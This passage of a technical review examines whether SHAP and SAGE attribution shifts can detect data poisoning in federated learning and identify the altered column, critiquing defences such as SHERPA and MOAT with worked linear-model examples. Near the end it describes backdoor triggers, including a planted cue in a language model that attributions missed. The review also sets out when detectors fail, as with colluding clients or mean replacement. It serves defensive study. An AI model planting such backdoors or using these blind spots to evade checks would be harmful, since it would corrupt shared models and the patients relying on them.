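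The exact ranks may be unreliable because the model was still changing when training stopped after 20 rounds. The detection rate for medical records rose from 0.3% in round 19 to 29.0% in round 20. The model's parameters moved a distance of 54.5 in that last round, compared with a final distance of 69.7 between the federated and centralised models. Much of the shift in attributions could therefore reflect the round in which training stopped.

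Robalino-Díaz and colleagues also used only one random seed, and their record counts are inconsistent. One client has 113 records in the description of the data but 3,049 test records in the results. The study is good evidence that large shifts can occur without an attack, but it doesn't reliably show how large they usually are.

### Building a clean reference distribution

A poisoning detector compares one federated model with another, so its baseline should be how much each feature's attribution varies between clean federated runs, not a centralised model. Neither Ducange and colleagues nor Robalino-Díaz and colleagues measured this variation. Ducange and colleagues rebuilt the background with ten seeds, which made little difference, but they did not repeat the training.

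To measure the variation, a researcher would train the same clean federation many times and calculate each feature's average absolute attribution $I_j$ on the same reference records. Each run would use a different random seed for the initial parameters and batch order, and a different sample of clients or of their patients. The researcher would also repeat the comparison with several background sets, using the same set for both models each time. Changing one of these factors at a time shows which causes the most variation, and changing them together gives the reference distribution. All runs should stop after the same number of rounds. If the model is still fluctuating, averaging the attributions over the last few rounds would make them more stable.

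The noise attack lowers blood pressure's score from 0.30 to 0.27. Whether this drop is unusual depends on how much the score varies across clean runs. If the standard deviation is 0.01, the drop is three standard deviations and deserves investigation. If it is 0.03, a drop at least this large would occur in about one clean run in six.

In the linear model, chance differences between patients set a lower limit on how much the weight varies. With $\beta=1$ and a noise variance of 1, the standard error of the weight is about $1/\sqrt{n}$ for $n$ training records. For ten hospitals with 1,000 records each, the standard error is 0.01, so a fall in the global weight from 1 to 0.9 is ten standard errors. With the 397 training records that Alruwaili and Moulahi used, the same fall is about two standard errors. Differences between hospitals and unfinished training would add to the variation.

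Checking many features also produces false alarms. If a server tests 40 features and flags any that fall outside the middle 95% of their clean values, it will flag an average of two per clean run. The server can instead express each feature's shift in standard deviations and record only the largest shift in each clean run. It then flags a model only if the model's largest shift exceeds nearly all of the recorded ones.

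Testing only the largest shift also requires fewer runs. With $R$ clean runs, the smallest possible p-value is $1/(R+1)$, so 19 runs are enough for a test at the 5% level. Testing each of the 40 features separately, with a Bonferroni correction that divides the 5% by 40, would take 799 runs.

Researchers can easily produce clean runs in a simulation, but a server in a real federation cannot be sure that any of its past runs were clean. It could use earlier rounds from a period it trusts, but patients and equipment change over time, commonly enough that methods exist to detect drift in individual features. As with the per-column check on updates, earlier rounds would not help against a hospital that had poisoned its data from the start.

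## Can attributions identify the poisoned clients?

A server with no trusted past runs can instead compare the hospitals' models within the same round. It computes each model's attributions on the same reference records and looks for hospitals whose attributions differ from the rest. Defences of this kind can catch many clients that corrupt their labels, but the best-documented one also flagged about a quarter of the honest clients on one table of network traffic and about a sixth on another. No one appears to have published a test of such a defence against clients that alter only a chosen column.

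### MOAT and z-scores

Manna, Kasyap and Tripathy proposed an early version, MOAT, in 2021. According to Sandeepa, Siniarski and colleagues in *SHERPA* (2024), MOAT converts SHAP attributions into z-scores, which measure how many standard deviations a client's value lies from the average across clients. MOAT flags a client as malicious if the client's score passes a threshold. *SHERPA* objects that a good threshold varies between datasets and is hard to know in advance.

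The number of attackers matters too. Suppose a share $\alpha$ of the hospitals have one attribution for blood pressure and all the others have another. However far apart the two values are, the size of the malicious hospitals' z-score is

$$|z|=\sqrt{\frac{1-\alpha}{\alpha}}$$

If one of ten hospitals is an attacker, it scores 3. If two are attackers, each scores 2, and if five are, each scores 1, the same as the honest hospitals. A threshold of 2.5 would catch a single attacker but miss two who altered their data in the same way.

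### How SHERPA works

Sandeepa and colleagues propose a defence, SHERPA, that uses clustering instead of a threshold on z-scores. A classifier gives each class its own probability, so SHAP can produce a separate list of attributions for each class. In the hospital example, one list explains the probability of a heart attack and the other the probability of no heart attack. For each class, SHERPA checks whether the clients' lists look alike.

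The server first picks a few reference records. These can come from the data the service provider used to train the initial model, or from a generative model. If neither is available, the server can use a record of zeros. It then computes a list of attributions for each combination of client model, class and reference record. With 20 clients, two classes and ten records, this gives 400 lists.

The HDBSCAN algorithm then treats each list as a point and clusters points that lie densely together. It doesn't require the number of clusters in advance. HDBSCAN measures the distance from each point to its $k$-th nearest neighbour, and treats any two points as at least as far apart as the larger of these distances for the two points. This pushes isolated points further from the dense groups. Points that fit no group become outliers, which SHERPA treats as one more cluster.

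If all the clients are honest, each cluster should contain lists for only one class. If a cluster mixes classes, every list in it adds one point to its client's suspicion score. The server excludes clients with above-average scores and reduces the weight of the others in proportion to their scores. With two classes and ten reference records, the highest possible score is 20, so a client that scores 3 and stays in the federation keeps 85% of its weight.

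This works well when malicious clients replace their labels with random ones. Their models learn little about any class, so all their lists tend to fall into one mixed cluster, while the honest clients' clusters remain pure. The honest clients don't need to be in the majority.

Because the cut-off is the average score, at least one client scores above it even with no attacker, unless all the scores are equal. The server excludes any such client. The printed algorithm also excludes clients whose score equals the average, so it would exclude every client if they all scored zero. Sandeepa and colleagues do not report how often SHERPA flags clients in a federation without attackers.

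### SHERPA's results on images and tables

Sandeepa and colleagues tested SHERPA on four datasets in a federation of 20 clients, half of which had random labels. Two are image datasets, MNIST (handwritten digits) and Fashion (clothing). The other two are tables of network traffic, which the model had to classify as normal or as one kind of attack.

| Dataset | Poisoned clients caught | Honest clients flagged | Detection accuracy |
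|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST (images) | 90% | 0% | 95.0% |
| Fashion (images) | 92% | 6% | 93.0% |
| NSL-KDD (table) | 98% | 24.4% | 86.8% |
| 5G-NIDD (table) | 86% | 16.4% | 84.8% |

The reported detection accuracy of over 90% holds only for the images. A larger federation did not help on NSL-KDD. With 100 clients, SHERPA detected 88% of the poisoned ones but still flagged 24.4% of the honest ones.

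The false alarms did little harm to the shared model. On NSL-KDD, poisoning lowered its accuracy from 95.7% to 93.8%, and SHERPA restored it to 95.3%. On 5G-NIDD, accuracy fell from 99.4% to 92.6% and recovered to 98.9%. The remaining honest clients probably had data similar to that of the honest clients SHERPA excluded, but hospitals may not have such similar data.

False alarms matter more when attackers are rare. If the NSL-KDD rates applied to ten hospitals, one of them malicious, SHERPA would almost always flag the attacker, but it would also flag 2.2 honest hospitals on average. Fewer than one in three flagged hospitals would be malicious. The real rates could be better or worse, because SHERPA's cut-off depends on the average score, which changes with the number of attackers.

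SHERPA's best results come from a comparison with other defences on MNIST. The table shows the percentage of clients that each defence classified correctly.

| Defence | 10% poisoned | 30% poisoned | 50% poisoned | 80% poisoned |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SHERPA | 100% | 100% | 100% | 98% |
| Krum | 96% | 72% | 55% | 60% |
| FoolsGold | 90% | 74% | 62% | 78% |
| MOAT | 67% | 62% | 43% | 66% |

These percentages can mislead. With 10% of clients poisoned, FoolsGold scored 90% by flagging nobody. SHERPA's figure for MNIST with half the clients poisoned is 100% here but 95% in the main results, so it depends on the run or the settings. The number of reference images may be one reason, since accuracy rose from 92.3% with one image to 99.8% with five in another test.

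### A test with swapped labels

*FedLAD* (Xiong, Dong and colleagues, 2025) tested SHERPA on an attack in which malicious clients swap two labels. The tests used images and news articles, and the ten clients had different mixtures of classes. SHERPA was the worst of the five existing defences at preventing the attack, and all five failed once more than half of the clients were malicious. By contrast, SHERPA achieved 98% on MNIST with 80% of clients poisoned. Xiong and colleagues had an interest in making their own defence look better than existing ones, but that would not explain why SHERPA did worse than the other four.

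They suggest that SHAP's sampling missed important features. SHERPA's algorithm, as printed, may be another cause. Suppose three of ten clients swap the digits 1 and 7. The honest clients' lists for 1 then fall into the same cluster as the malicious clients' lists for 7. Because this cluster mixes classes, all ten clients get a point. The other cluster is mixed too, so each client gets a second point. The scores are equal, so the server can't use them to identify the clients that swapped the labels.

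Sandeepa and colleagues show this pattern of clusters in a plot, but they measured the effect on accuracy with random labels and do not report a separate detection rate for swapped labels. Their software may differ from the algorithm printed in the paper. The server could give points only to the lists in a cluster's minority class, but this would work only if most clients were honest.

### Altered columns leave a different pattern

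Sandeepa and colleagues suggest that SHERPA could also show which features a client has poisoned. Their malicious clients altered only labels, so the experiments contained no poisoned feature to find.

Label and feature poisoning affect attributions differently. For example, a hospital might train a linear model on 40 independent, standardised features that would normally have equal weights. If its labels are random, they are unrelated to every feature, so all 40 weights fall to about zero. If it instead adds noise of variance 1 to blood pressure, only that feature's weight changes, falling by half.

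SHERPA compares whole lists, so a change in one column adds little to the distance between them, as with distances between whole updates. Suppose each attribution for a reference record is about 1 in size and varies between honest hospitals with a standard deviation of 0.1. Two honest lists are then typically 0.89 apart. The list from the hospital with noisy blood pressure readings is 1.02 from an honest one, while the list from the hospital with random labels is 6.4 away.

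Even a list that stood out might not raise the hospital's suspicion score. In a two-class problem the probabilities add up to 1, so the attributions for one class are the negatives of those for the other. A list with one of its 40 attributions halved is still far closer to the honest lists for its own class than to those for the other class, so it would probably fall in a cluster that contains only one class and add no points. If it became an outlier, it would add a point only if the outliers included lists from both classes, and an honest hospital with unusual patients could gain a point in the same way.

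A column that dominates the prediction is an exception. Suppose blood pressure has an attribution of 3 and four other columns have attributions of 1 each. Flipping the sign of blood pressure's attribution leaves the list 6 away from honest hospitals' lists for its own class, but only 4 away from their lists for the other class. The clusters would then mix classes, but SHERPA's printed rule would give points to both honest and malicious hospitals, as it does with swapped labels.

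### SHAP-weighted aggregation

Singh, Roy and So (2025), in *Zero-Trust Agentic Federated Learning for Secure IIoT Defense Systems*, use attributions both to exclude clients and to weight the rest. Their clients are industrial devices that detect network attacks. Groups of devices send their models to intermediate servers, which compute SHAP attributions on shared validation records. Each device gets a stability score:

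$$s_i=1-\frac{\lVert\phi_i-\phi_{\text{ref}}\rVert}{\lVert\phi_{\text{ref}}\rVert}$$

Here $\phi_i$ is the device's list of feature importances and $\phi_{\text{ref}}$ is a reference list. A device scores 1 if its list is the same as the reference and 0.5 if its importances are all half as large.

The server excludes devices that score more than two standard deviations below the average. It weights each of the others by the product of its stability score, its accuracy on validation data and the square root of its number of records. If the combined model's accuracy falls too far below the previous round's, the server restores the previous model.

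Singh and colleagues tested this on three tabular datasets of network traffic with 100 simulated devices. When 30% of devices flipped labels in one dataset, Edge-IIoTset, plain averaging reached 67.8% accuracy. Adding SHAP-weighted aggregation alone raised this to 91.4%, and the full system, which also authenticates devices and trains them on adversarial examples, reached 93.2%. The best competing defence reached 90.1%.

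The improvement may not come mainly from the attributions, because this form of aggregation also uses validation accuracy. Singh and colleagues report average stability scores of 0.89 for honest devices and 0.42 for malicious ones, but not the share of malicious devices that the server excluded. If 30% of devices scored 0.42 and the rest 0.89, the average would be 0.75 and the cut-off, two standard deviations lower, would be 0.32, so the server would exclude no devices. By the earlier z-score formula, this kind of cut-off misses any group of malicious devices that all have the same score and make up 20% or more of the total.

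The stability scores would still reduce the malicious devices' share of the total weight from 30% to 17%. The rest of the protection would have to come from the other parts of the aggregation. The cut-off could work better if the standard deviation covered only honest devices, as in Singh and colleagues' theorem, but a real server has no labels showing which devices are honest. They report that detection weakens when more than a quarter of the devices collude. With 40% of devices malicious, accuracy fell to 78.4%.

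Under their theorem, the server will exclude a malicious device with a probability above 75% if its attack is large enough. However, the proof assumes that any poisoned update shifts the attributions by at least a fixed multiple of the update's size. An experiment would need to establish whether this is true of feature-specific poisoning.

Altering one column would barely change the stability score. With 40 equally important features, halving one attribution would lower a typical honest client's score from 0.89 to 0.86. Singh and colleagues also compress the original columns into 40 principal components, each a weighted mixture of the columns, so the attributions would refer to mixtures instead of columns. Altering one column could therefore change many components slightly.

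### Work on network traffic in 2026

Newer systems also apply SHAP to federated intrusion detection, but mainly to explain the models' predictions. *XAI FL-IDS* (2026) tracks feature importance locally and in the global model, which could provide data for comparing clients. *XAI-SOH-FL* (2026) computes SHAP values only after aggregation, too late to compare clients.

To hide individual explanations, the clients in *Explainable Federated Learning via Global-Local Attribution Alignment* (2026) add noise to their attribution summaries, and the server sees only the combined result. It therefore cannot compare clients either. No study from 2026 appears to have repeated SHERPA's detection test on tabular data.

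### False alarms against honest clients

Singh and colleagues measured false alarms in an extreme case where each device had data from only one class. The server wrongly flagged 8.2% of honest devices. Each device has a trust score of at most 1, which halves whenever the server excludes its update. A device with a score below 0.6 goes into quarantine until it passes five identity checks in a row. One false alarm would therefore quarantine even a device with a perfect record, because its score would fall to 0.5.

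If an honest device had an independent 8.2% chance of being flagged in each round, it would enter quarantine after about 12 rounds on average and then miss about five. In practice, the same unusual devices would probably be flagged repeatedly.

Zheng's *Exploring Visual Explanations for Defending Federated Learning against Poisoning Attacks* reduces false alarms on images by flagging a client only if its explanations look suspicious over several rounds. If SHERPA's errors on NSL-KDD were independent between rounds, requiring a flag in at least four of five rounds would cut false alarms from 24.4% to 1.4% and still catch over 99% of poisoned clients. But this doesn't help when an honest client looks suspicious in every round, such as a hospital with older patients.

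Judging clients by their usefulness can also exclude honest ones. *Fairness-Aware Federated Learning with Trajectory Shapley Value* (2026) computes Shapley values for clients instead of features, measuring how much each client's updates improve the model on the server's validation data. When 20% of clients were malicious, all the malicious clients received zero weight, but so did many honest clients whose data differed from the rest. A hospital with patients unlike those in the validation data could lose its influence on the model in the same way.

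### Reference data and cost

The number of reference records can determine whether a comparison between clients works. When the task was to classify faces as male or female, SHERPA's detection accuracy was 56% with one reference image and 94% with five. With only two classes, each image gives the clustering algorithm few lists to compare. A hospital model that predicts heart attacks also has only two classes, so the comparison would probably need several reference patients too.

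A record of zeros may be useless for computing attributions on tabular data. If the columns are standardised, that record describes the average patient. In a linear model, the average patient's attributions against an average background are all zero, whatever the weights. Singh and colleagues use real validation data, including 100 background records at each intermediate server. They warn that explanations computed on shared data could reveal how its features are distributed.

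Computing time is a smaller obstacle for tables. With 20 clients, SHERPA took 1.3 seconds on NSL-KDD and 16 seconds on MNIST, which has many more features. The time on MNIST grew in proportion to the number of clients. In tests by Xiong and colleagues, SHERPA took 58 minutes on one image dataset, compared with 46 for Krum, but was slightly faster than Krum on another. In Singh and colleagues' system, SHAP added 3.1 seconds to each round, and training on adversarial examples added 6.9.

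## Can attribution shifts show which feature was altered?

After a server identifies a suspicious hospital, the hospital's staff need to know which column to check. Attribution shifts can point to the altered column, but that column does not always have the largest shift. When one column becomes unreliable, the model relies more on columns that carry similar information, so their attributions shift too.

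No one appears to have published an experiment that poisons chosen columns at some clients and measures how often attributions identify those columns. Nowroozi and colleagues poisoned a chosen column but did not measure how its attribution changed. The closest experiment studied noise in one column as non-malicious drift. Its method ranked the noisy column first or close to first on three of four real tables.

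### How correlated columns share the damage

Suppose every hospital has the same standardised features, with covariance matrix $\Sigma$, and the outcome depends on them through the weights $\beta$. A malicious hospital adds noise of variance $\tau^2$ to feature 1. Because the noise is unrelated to anything else, it raises the variance of feature 1 and leaves every other covariance unchanged. If the hospital trains until its error stops falling, its weights $w$ satisfy

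$$(\Sigma+\tau^2e_1e_1^\top)\,w=\Sigma\beta$$

where $e_1$ is a vector with 1 in the first place and 0 elsewhere. The Sherman–Morrison formula, which gives the inverse of a matrix after this kind of change, leads to

$$w-\beta=-\frac{\tau^2\beta_1}{1+\tau^2P_{11}}\,P_{\cdot1}$$

Here $P=\Sigma^{-1}$, $P_{\cdot1}$ is its first column and $P_{11}$ is the first entry in that column.

If the model doesn't use feature 1, then $\beta_1=0$, and adding noise to that feature does no harm and doesn't change the weights or the attributions. If the model does use feature 1, the weight of every feature with a nonzero entry in $P_{\cdot1}$ changes. For each unit that the weight of feature 1 falls, the weight of feature $j$ rises by $-P_{j1}/P_{11}$, which is feature $j$'s coefficient in a regression that predicts feature 1 from all the others. In effect, the model replaces part of the noisy column with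 a prediction of it from the other columns.

For example, suppose the table has one blood pressure reading taken at the clinic and one taken by the patient at home. The two have a correlation of 0.8, and the outcome depends only on the clinic reading, so $\beta=(1,0)$. If a malicious hospital adds noise of variance 1 to the clinic reading, its weights become 0.26 for the clinic reading and 0.59 for the home reading. The clinic reading has the larger shift, −0.74 compared with +0.59, but the home reading now has the larger attribution. An analyst who saw only this hospital's importance ranking might therefore suspect that the home reading was altered.

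With two standardised features, the altered one always shifts more, because the coefficient that links them is their correlation, which is less than 1 in size. This guarantee disappears with three. Suppose features 1 and 2 have a correlation of 0.6, features 1 and 3 of 0.1, and features 2 and 3 of 0.8. Then

$$P_{\cdot1}=(4.19,\,-6.05,\,4.42)$$

Noise in feature 1 therefore shifts feature 2 by 1.44 times as much as feature 1, and feature 3 by 1.06 times as much. With $\beta=(1,0,0)$ and noise of variance 1, the shifts are −0.81, +1.17 and −0.85. Choosing the feature with the largest shift would wrongly identify feature 2, while feature 1, which was altered, has the smallest shift in magnitude.

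Averaging does not solve this problem. If 20% of equally sized hospitals add the noise and every hospital trains fully, each shift in the global model is one fifth as large, so their order stays the same. With one local step per round, the model instead reaches the pooled optimum, where the shifts also keep the same proportions.

Formulas like this can predict the effect of poisoning in a linear model very closely. *A Linear Approach to Data Poisoning* (2025) tested one on handwritten digits with a poisoned pixel. The formula predicted that access to this pixel would reduce the squared error on the training data by 0.850429, and the measured reduction was 0.850399. However, the pixel was a planted cue rather than a noisy column, and the formula may not hold for neural networks.

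### Other alterations leave other patterns

The pattern of shifts depends on what the attacker does to the column. The next table uses the clinic and home readings again and assumes full local training. Its last column compares the models in another way. The server subtracts the clean model's prediction from the suspect model's for each reference record, then computes the covariance of this difference with each feature.

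| Alteration of the clinic reading | Malicious hospital's weights (clinic, home) | Shift in weights | Covariance with the change in predictions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Noise of variance 1 | 0.26, 0.59 | −0.74, +0.59 | −0.26, 0 |
| Random values from the same column | 0, 0.80 | −1.00, +0.80 | −0.36, 0 |
| Flipped sign | −1.00, 0 | −2.00, 0 | −2.00, −1.60 |
| Replacement by the mean | 1.00, 0.80 | 0, +0.80 | +0.64, +0.80 |

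Replacement by the mean is the most misleading case. With only one feature, it left no trace in any model, but when there is a correlated second column, it shifts the weight of that unaltered column and not the altered one. The malicious hospital's data provide no information about the weight of the clinic reading, so that weight stays at the value the server sent, and training adjusts the weight of the home reading to fit the outcome instead. In the global model, the weights settle at 1 for the clinic reading and 0.16 for the home reading.

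The sign flip is easy to trace to the altered column here, because only that column's weight changes. But it changes from 1 to −1, which leaves the average absolute attribution the same, so the server has to keep the sign of the attributions to detect the flip. The amount of local training also matters more than it did with one feature. If two of ten hospitals flip the sign and every hospital takes one local step per round, the global weights are 0.28 and 0.67, compared with 0.60 and 0 after full local training.

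For noise and random replacement, the covariance check identifies the altered column because multiplying the shift by $\Sigma$ cancels the correlations. In the three-feature example, the covariances are −0.19, 0 and 0, so the check identifies feature 1 even though its weight shifted least. The check needs reference records with the same correlations as the hospital's own data, and it identifies the wrong column when values are replaced by the mean. It is derived from the algebra and has not been tested as a defence.

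*Explaining Concept Shift with Interpretable Feature Attribution* takes a related approach to ordinary changes between datasets. Its method, SGShift, looks for a small set of features that together explain why a model performs worse on new data. Choosing features jointly makes sense when they are correlated, because a feature that only compensates for another may be unnecessary once the other is included. To use SGShift, a server would need labelled records affected by the change, but in a federation those records stay at the hospital.

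### A standardised test

Some attributions vary more than others between clean runs, so the same shift can be alarming in one column and ordinary in another. A fairer measure divides each shift by its clean spread:

$$z_j=\frac{A_j-\bar A_j}{s_j}$$

where $A_j$ is the attribution of feature $j$ in the suspect model, and $\bar A_j$ and $s_j$ are its mean and standard deviation over clean runs, computed on the same reference records. In a linear model, the signed weight can serve as $A_j$.

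Standardising can also correct the ranking. If the clean runs differ only because they drew different patients, the standard deviation of a linear weight is proportional to $\sqrt{P_{jj}}$. After a noise attack, the ratio of two standardised shifts is then

$$\left|\frac{z_j}{z_1}\right|=\frac{|P_{j1}|}{\sqrt{P_{jj}P_{11}}}$$

This ratio is the size of the partial correlation between the two features (their correlation after accounting for all the others), so it cannot exceed 1. In the three-feature example, it is 0.87 for feature 2 and 0.79 for feature 3, so feature 1, the altered feature, now ranks first. Feature 2 had the largest raw shift partly because its weight varies most between clean runs.

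This result may not hold when hospitals differ. If the home readings vary little between honest hospitals but the clinic readings vary a lot, dividing by the clean spread could rank the home readings first. Standardising also cannot help when values are replaced by the mean, because the altered column's weight has not shifted.

With one feature, a shift is significant at the 5% level if $|z|$ exceeds 1.96. With 40 features, the Bonferroni correction raises this threshold to about 3.23. The earlier drop in blood pressure's score from 0.30 to 0.27, with a clean standard deviation of 0.01, gives $|z| = 3$, just below the corrected threshold.

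This calculation assumes that the clean values follow a normal distribution and that their mean and spread are known accurately. Estimating them from only 20 clean runs raises the threshold to about 3.9. The test based on the largest shift in each clean run does not require normality.

A column can show a significant shift even if no one altered it. If the malicious hospital in the three-feature example has 1,000 records and the outcome's random part has a variance of 1, the standardised shifts are about −12.5, +10.9 and −9.9, all far beyond 3.23 in size. The test correctly shows that the model uses all three features differently, but only the ranking of the shifts by size suggests which feature to check first.

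Moderate poisoning may not shift attributions significantly. *Explainable AI Based Diagnosis of Poisoning Attacks in Evolutionary Swarms* (2025) compared the SHAP values of clean and poisoned models that predict strategies from the positions of agents on a grid. The difference was not significant with 20% poisoning ($p=0.26$), but it was with 30% and 40% (both $p<0.001$). At 40%, the model's performance had already fallen to 63%. The test compared the features' effects as a whole, so it could detect a change but not attribute it to a particular feature.

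### Grouping correlated columns

When several columns carry nearly the same information, the server may do better to look for the altered group than the altered column. It treats the columns in a group as one player in the Shapley calculation, so they enter and leave the model together and receive a joint attribution.

In the three-feature example, features 2 and 3 have a correlation of 0.8 and could form a group. After the noise attack, their weights are +1.17 and −0.85. Because the two features usually rise and fall together, their contributions largely cancel. The standard deviation of their joint contribution rises from 0 to 0.70, while that of feature 1 falls by 0.81. With this grouping, the altered feature, feature 1, has the largest shift even without standardising.

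If the altered column is in the group, grouping hides part of the damage. In the two-reading example, the clinic reading's attribution falls by 74%, but the joint attribution of the clinic and home readings falls by only 18%. The 18% drop is more meaningful because it reflects the loss of information that the home reading could not replace. The hospital would then have to check both columns.

Grouping also reduces the number of tests. If 40 columns form 15 groups, the Bonferroni threshold falls from 3.23 to about 2.9. The server should choose the groups from clean data before looking at the shifts, because choosing them afterwards would make a chance result look significant.

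### Finding a drifting column in a federation

*Explainable Federated Learning* (Jagtani, Ropinski and Kasneci, 2026) comes closest to testing localisation. It tries to identify which features make a federated model worse when the clients' data changes, using SAGE (Shapley Additive Global Importance), which applies the Shapley formula to the model's loss instead of its prediction.

To calculate it, Jagtani and colleagues define $v(S)$ as the average loss when the model has only the features in $S$ and draws the rest from background records. The SAGE values then divide up the total reduction in loss:

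$$\sum_j\phi_j=v(\varnothing)-v(D)$$

A feature gets a high value if knowing it makes the predictions more accurate. Each client computes these values for the global model on its own test records, using its own background data, and the server takes a weighted average of the clients' values.

SAGE uses the labels, so it can reveal alterations that the average size of SHAP values misses. In the one-feature model, two hospitals flipped the sign of their blood pressure column, and the global weight fell to $0.6\beta$. Average absolute SHAP values were the same at every hospital. With squared error and the definition above, the SAGE value is $2w$ times the covariance of the column with the outcome, which is $+1.2\beta^2$ at an honest hospital and $-1.2\beta^2$ at a malicious one. The negative value means that the blood pressure reading now makes predictions worse at the malicious hospital.

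The system ranks features by how much their attributions have changed, but only after the clients' losses trigger an alarm. In each round, it compares these losses with those from recent rounds by measuring how far one set of values would have to move to match the other, relative to the spread of the earlier losses. It raises the alarm if this score stays above a threshold for several rounds in a row, starting in a round when the average loss rose.

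Jagtani and colleagues tested this on six datasets with four to ten clients and five runs each. In four of the experiments, they added noise to one named column partway through training. They scored the rankings by mean reciprocal rank, which averages 1 divided by the position of the correct column. A score of 1 means the correct column always came first, and always coming second would give 0.5.

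| Dataset and noisy column | Change in average SAGE | Change in average SHAP | Change in distribution of SAGE across clients |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wine quality, alcohol | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| Heart disease, type of chest pain | 1.00 | 1.00 | 0.50 |
| Diabetes, glucose | 0.87 | 0.90 | 0.54 |
| Credit risk, loan duration | 0.33 | 0.52 | 0.46 |

On the first three datasets, the average attributions nearly always identified the altered column. The credit data was harder for every method. An altered column that always ranked third would score 0.33, which could still help someone decide which of 20 columns to inspect first. Correlated columns may partly explain why the credit data was harder, since longer loans also tend to be larger, but Jagtani and colleagues do not test this.

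The average across clients can also hide a change. In a demonstration on synthetic data, one feature became more important for some clients after round 20. Its SAGE value rose at a client with changed data and fell at a client with unchanged data, so the average barely moved. Jagtani and colleagues therefore recommend looking at the distribution across clients. In their own results, however, the average was better for identifying the altered features. Over all six datasets, it scored 0.81 with SAGE and 0.85 with SHAP, compared with 0.66 and 0.67 for the distribution. They suggest that noise in individual clients' attributions makes the distribution less reliable.

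The distribution of losses worked well for detecting that a change had occurred, with an average F1 score, which combines missed changes and false alarms, of 0.97 and an average delay of 1.9 rounds. The best standard method scored 0.78 with a delay of 3.0 rounds. (One version of the abstract gives older figures, with four datasets, a delay about 25% shorter than usual and an error of about 8.5% in approximating centralised SAGE.) In the newer results, the average error in the SAGE values was at most about 0.01 with the recommended settings. But the rank correlation with centralised SAGE was only about 0.4 on the wine data and 0.5 on the diabetes data, so small errors can still reorder the features.

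These results are encouraging, but a column poisoned in an attack could be harder to locate. The experiments had a clean period before the noise began, while a malicious hospital could poison its data from the start. The alarm also depends on the loss, which a small alteration may barely change. Jagtani and colleagues do not report how many clients received the noise in each experiment, so it is unclear whether the method would work with one noisy hospital in ten. Because the clients compute attributions on their own test records, a shift may come from the noisy column itself as well as from a change in the model.

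The alarm threshold corrects for the number of rounds, not the number of features. After an alarm, some feature always ranks first, even if changed labels caused the alarm. If the standardised test were added to the ranking, the result could be that no feature is identified.

### Watching chosen features in a hypothyroid model

A hospital may already know which columns an attacker would want to alter. In *Using XAI Techniques to Detect Targeted Data Poisoning Attacks on Healthcare Applications*, Megdadi and Butt (2025) propose measuring the global impact of a few selected features and issuing a warning when any feature's impact crosses a preset threshold. Their case study is a centralised model that diagnoses hypothyroidism, and poisoned data could delay treatment.

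Watching five columns instead of 40 reduces false alarms and allows a lower threshold. But Megdadi and Butt acknowledge that the method needs some prior knowledge of the attacker's goals and can produce false positives and negatives. Correlated features can also mislead the hospital. If someone replaced the clinic readings with their mean, a hospital watching only the clinic column would see no change in that column's impact, while one watching the home readings would get a warning about a column nobody had altered.

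### Triggers that rarely appear

Average attributions are a poor way to find a backdoor trigger. Suppose a blood pressure of exactly 212 makes the model predict low risk, and one reference record in 1,000 has this value. If the attribution of blood pressure has a size of 2.0 for that record and averages 0.30 for the others, the overall average rises by only 0.0017. If no reference record has the value, the average doesn't change.

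Shakhovska, Izonin and Mitoulis (2026), in *Prediction certification cannot replace explanation certification*, tested two ways of looking for such a trigger in models that predict how widely Telegram users will forward a message. The attackers planted a rare word cue in messages of the widely forwarded class. For a linear model, the test measured the shift in coefficients, which requires no message containing the cue. As the share of poisoned messages in the class rose to 80%, half of the 20 largest increases were in features belonging to the cue. The attack's success rose from 28% to 88%, while accuracy on matching validation data improved from 73% to 89%.

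Attribution shifts located the altered feature well but were less effective at detecting the attack. The overall drift in the linear model's coefficients rose from 0.10 to 0.18, still below the limit of 0.20 that Shakhovska and colleagues use elsewhere for an unstable explanation. An analyst would have had to look at individual features to notice the attack.

With a language model, the attack succeeded 99% of the time when 20% of the class was poisoned, but the attributions did not reveal it. Shakhovska and colleagues computed them on clean messages without the trigger. SHAP would have the same problem with tabular data. If a column is constant in the reference records, then $x_j-\bar x_j$ is zero and so is its attribution, however large its weight. A server that can read the weights of a linear model should therefore check them directly.

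When the reference records do contain a few triggers, it helps to look at the extreme values instead of the average. *UTrace* (2024) traces a poisoned prediction back to the user whose data caused it. It scores how strongly each training record influenced the prediction, then averages only the $k$ highest scores for each user, because averaging all of them would lose the signal when just 0.1% of a user's records are poisoned. A server could similarly compare each feature's largest attributions, though extreme values also vary more between clean runs.

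Another option is to create the missing values. Spelter, Loevenich and colleagues (2026), in *Analyzing and Mitigating Poisoning Attacks on Flow-Based Intrusion Detection*, search a centralised model of network traffic for triggers. They change one feature at a time in attack records by shifting its value, setting it to a constant or replacing it with one drawn from harmless traffic. For each feature, they record the smallest change that makes the model classify at least a set share of the attacks as harmless, and the highest share they can achieve.

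A clean model is also sensitive to some features, so the search is repeated on a baseline model trained to imitate harmless behaviour on a small set of trusted records. The features are then ranked by how much the two models differ. This comparison made a large difference when the attacker had poisoned the rate of backward packets, which travel from the destination back to the source. That feature ranked 21st in a search of the poisoned model alone, but first in the comparison with the baseline.

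| Poisoned feature | Its rank | Its score | Best score of another feature |
|---|---|---|---|
| Duration of the connection | 1 | 1.070 | 0.667 |
| Total time between backward packets | 2 | 0.889 | 0.914 |

In the second row, the unaltered rate of backward packets came first, although Spelter and colleagues write that the poisoned feature stands out clearly in every scenario. This rate is closely related to the time between backward packets. One would expect this result if correlated features share the effect of the poison, but Spelter and colleagues do not measure the correlation.

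Their score divides each kind of difference by the largest value found for any feature, so the feature with the largest difference always scores at least 0.667, even if both models are clean and differ only slightly. The score can help find a trigger that an analyst already suspects, but it cannot establish that there is one. Comparing several clean models with the baseline would show how large the unscaled differences usually are.

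### Can the server tell drift from an attack?

Attributions measure which features a model uses, so they can't show why the data changed. A worn blood pressure cuff can add the same noise to a column as a dishonest administrator. The data, model updates and attribution shifts are then identical in both cases, so no test on the model can distinguish the faulty cuff from deliberate tampering.

*Privacy Preserving Machine Learning Workflow* (2026) accepts this and defines client drift as any significant shift in a client's data or behaviour, whether the cause is an attack, a labelling error or a change in the data. Its workflow removes the client in the same round that it detects the shift. This protects the global model whatever the cause, but if the cause is a new type of patient, it also removes the records the model most needs to learn from.

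A faulty device usually affects patients regardless of their diagnosis, so an error that depends on the label, such as sick patients receiving readings typical of healthy ones, is less likely to have an innocent cause. A coding mistake could still produce one by reversing a column. The column's overall distribution may look normal in both cases, so the hospital has to check the readings of sick and healthy patients separately. A server could request the average reading for each group without seeing any records, but it would have to trust the hospital's answer.

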